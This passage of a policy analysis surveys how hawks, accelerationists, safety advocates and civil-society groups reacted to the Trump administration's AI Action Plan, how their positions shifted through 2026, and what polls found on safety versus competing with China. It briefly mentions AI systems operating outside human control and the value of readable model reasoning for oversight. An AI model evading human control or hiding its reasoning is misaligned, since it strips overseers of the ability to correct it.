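Anthropic was "encouraged" by the plan and pointed out that many of the recommendations matched its own submission. Its main reservation, apart from the H20, was about transparency, where it "would have liked to see the report do more". It wanted a national requirement for leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities. It also opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety framework, so it was mostly asking other developers to do what it already did.

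Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) liked similar parts of the plan and wanted similar additions. They found the plan much stronger on monitoring foreign developers than on learning what American companies were doing with unreleased models, and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers. Two of them thought the focus on beating China played down the danger to both countries of AI systems operating outside anyone's control. They proposed that the two governments agree to preserve features that make AI easier to control, such as the way current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read.

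Jenny Marron of the same institute pointed out that Trump's three accompanying orders promoted American AI but did nothing to advance the plan's security proposals. Trump did not sign an order on testing frontier models until June 2026.

#### Whether the rhetoric mattered more

Mowshowitz soon qualified his review. After talking with a critic who put much more weight on the rhetoric, and seeing how positive everyone else was, he agreed that he should have been clearer that he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall policy path terrible. Another reader urged him to keep to specifics, because many people were already commenting on Trump but few could judge the proposals.

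The critic had a serious point. The plan is not binding, so much of its effect depends on what officials and foreign governments think the White House wants. Duffy thought treating allies as markets to capture might please Americans but would be "discordant abroad". The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the plan's first line was also reacting to its rhetoric, and had probably not studied its recommendations for CAISI.

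Events since then have supported each side on different subjects. Trump's December 2025 order on state laws was easier to predict from the plan's rhetoric than from its substance. The substance was the better guide to testing, since CAISI went on to evaluate dozens of models.

### Critics outside the three camps

Congressional Democrats were much less pleased. Mowshowitz reproduced a statement in which a group of them called the administration's fixation on "anti-woke" AI "definitionally not neutral" and said the administration was telling developers to adopt Trump's ideology "or pay the price". They accused the White House of creating a "wild west" in which companies could release models without accountability, while threatening the states that had stepped in. They also raised the subject of artificial general intelligence. Mowshowitz shared some of their worries but thought the plan was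 not the main cause.

More than 90 groups, including labor, consumer, environmental and economic justice organizations, announced a rival "People's AI Action Plan" before the White House published its own. In their launch statement, published by the AI Now Institute, the groups said that technology companies had written the White House plan to promote AI "that's used on us, not by us". They had not seen the final text, so they were judging the administration and its allies more than the recommendations. Their claim also oversimplifies who wrote the plan, although companies did get much of what they had asked for.

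Few civil-society groups changed their minds after reading the plan. On the day the plan came out, EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) said the White House had ignored well-documented harms to people and the environment. Demand Progress's *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) announced that more than 140 groups wanted Trump to drop the funding condition, which they saw as another form of the moratorium the Senate had rejected.

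Unions representing actors, directors and writers criticized the plan for not addressing copyright. According to Rosen, they said that taking creators' work without consent or payment would harm "American leadership in AI". OpenAI had already cited the race with China to argue the opposite.

Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains conflicting views. Niam Yaraghi thought that open models and supervised experiments could speed up medical research. Ivan Lopez thought the "try-first" culture the White House wanted would do more harm than good in medicine. He cited a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care had used real patient data.

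Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, accepted the White House's opening claim about the largest ecosystem but argued that the plan would not produce one. He wrote that without a policy to protect competition at home, a few dominant companies would hold back the smaller ones that usually drive innovation. This objection is more damaging than a general appeal for regulation because it is based on the White House's own goal.

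Several others at Brookings pointed to cuts in science. In the plan, the White House gave the National Science Foundation many tasks, including creating new research labs and widening access to computing. According to Raj Korpan, the administration had already canceled more than 1,600 of the foundation's grants.

Leslie Abrahams of CSIS worried about electricity bills. If a utility builds new power lines for a data center and spreads the cost across all its customers, households pay for part of the AI race. Hawks, accelerationists and safety advocates argued about whether AI would be powerful, safe and American, while many critics outside those camps asked who would pay for it and who would benefit.

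### The three camps compared

The table gives each camp's main reaction to the six proposals. Individuals often disagreed with their own side.

| Proposal | Hawks | Accelerationists | Safety advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer rules, pressure on states | Split: Cruz wanted to override state laws, Hawley did not | Strong approval | Against blocking state laws while there is no federal one |
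| Exports to allies | Approval, with doubts about money, staff and allies' fear of dependence | Approval | Willing to accept chip sales under security rules |
| Chip controls | Approval of the text, anger over the H20 | Split: the Foundation for American Innovation wanted strong controls, Sacks defended the H20 sales | Approval of the text, opposition to the H20 sales |
| Open-weight models | Split between competing with Chinese models and cutting China off | Approval | Wary, because nobody can recall the weights |
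| Model testing | Approval, with questions about who acts on a bad result | Approval from the foundation, which wanted more oversight | Approval, with calls for compulsory transparency |
| Biosecurity | Approval | Approval | Approval, though many wanted more |

All three camps agreed most on testing and biosecurity, where the White House relied least on the race with China to make its case. Officials and their critics constantly cited the race in the debates over state laws and chip sales to China, which divided the camps most. The race argument therefore does not seem to have united them.

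### Why opposed groups welcomed the same text

Low expectations are the simplest explanation for the safety advocates' favorable reviews, but they can't be the only one. Transformer called expectations "rock bottom" after months of accelerationist rhetoric from the administration, and Mowshowitz had feared that the plan would do more harm than good. But the groups behind the People's AI Action Plan also expected the worst, and those that commented on the published text still disliked it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had good reason to expect a plan it would like, was also pleased. Surprise probably affected the tone of the safety advocates' reviews more than their conclusions.

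Another explanation is that many proposals served several aims at once. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, credited the warm reception to an awareness that "safety and innovation aren't conflicting values". Mowshowitz argued more carefully that the two would eventually conflict, but that the United States was far from that point. Research on controlling AI, for example, appealed both to people who wanted to use the technology quickly and to people who feared it. This explanation fits the table, where the camps agreed on measures that could serve all of them. It also explains why civil-society groups stayed unhappy, since a test for weapons risks does little for a worker who loses a job or a tenant whom an algorithm rejects.

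The White House also left the hardest choices open. It did not say whether chips like the H20 were too advanced to sell to China, or which state laws were "prudent". Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that nobody had said what would happen when a test showed that a model was dangerous. Frazier called the result "a political compromise, delaying tough decisions".

The groups largely split when the administration made those choices, as would be expected if silence had helped to hold them together. The H200 decision angered hawks and safety advocates, and the December 2025 order on state laws divided Republicans. But when the administration finally issued its rules on DNA orders, critics mainly complained that they did not go far enough, which suggests that the agreement on biosecurity was real.

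The plan was also easy to praise because it cost no one any money and forced no company to do anything. Groups that wanted influence over the next steps also had a reason to be polite. Anthropic ended its statement by looking forward to working with the administration. Some of the praise was therefore meant to secure access, though how much can't be measured from public statements.

Hawks, accelerationists and safety advocates welcomed the plan largely because their aims overlapped and because the White House gave each camp something it wanted, while putting off decisions that would have required one of them to give something up.

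### Who had changed position by late 2026

Frazier wrote in July 2025 that any notion of halting AI development was "definitively off the table". Less than 14 months later, Amodei was calling for development to wait, with support from Altman and Musk. All three men's positions had changed considerably since their companies commented on the plan. They kept competing, though, so what they asked of governments had changed more than what their companies did.

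Some free-market supporters grew disappointed with the results. In July 2025, R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described the plan as a roadmap for "unleashing private sector-led innovation". By August 2026, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the same institute, thought the country was in "the worst of all worlds". In R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026), he complained of arbitrary federal decisions, a Congress that could not pass a law, 1,800 state bills and a threat from Chinese open models. His goals had not changed, but he had lost confidence that the administration would achieve them.

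Moolenaar did not change his position, and the administration sometimes moved closer to it. In April 2026 he supported its measures against distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). In June he praised it for blocking chip sales to Chinese companies outside mainland China, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). He still wanted Congress to pass his SCALE Act, which would write a clear standard for chip exports into law, where a later trade deal could not easily change it.

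Trump's own tone had softened by November 2026, while Sacks still warned that regulation would lose the race.

### Beating China or keeping safety rules: what polls found

Frazier thought the plan's political support might depend on the public not caring much about AI. That could no longer be assumed by September 2026, when 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

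Unlike those questions, several other polls made respondents choose between safety and winning. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* gives results from March 2025, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a later survey by the same company. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup poll. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll.

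| Poll | The choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change Research, March 2025 | "Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", or fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risks rise | 62% strict rules, 20% fewer rules |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% fastest development, 11% unsure |
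| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the United States may give up its lead to China, or less regulation | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

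The answers depend heavily on how these questions were worded. The Gallup question did not mention China, and it asked about keeping rules, which sounds less drastic than adding them. The AI Policy Institute told people that the standards would address bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and the alternative it offered them was no regulation. Few politicians defend that position, so the 70-point margin is weak evidence of how people would judge a real bill.

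The April 2026 question from Change Research is closer to the argument in Washington because it names China as the country that might take the lead. Most voters still chose stricter rules, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. Respondents to the Politico poll were much more hesitant, even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Its question was about slowing down and falling behind, while the other polls' questions were about rules. Many Americans apparently accept the risk that a rule might slow companies down, but are less supportive when slowing them down is the goal.

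Even so, the public appears to care about leading. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents in a spring 2025 survey rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the plan's view of AI as a race that America must win. That reading is too strong, because a 6 is mild support and RAND did not ask people what they would give up to win.

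In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of respondents said in June 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to RAND's figure, but nearly half of that group chose the more moderate answer. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call a lead extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

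The public also disagrees with Trump about who is winning. In the same Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Yet 64% of adults in another poll said AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). That poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), also asked about the government's priorities one at a time. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

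Voters were furthest from the administration on state laws and voluntary testing. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 16% would stop states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passed federal rules, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. For advanced AI, 65% wanted required reviews and 22% preferred voluntary ones.
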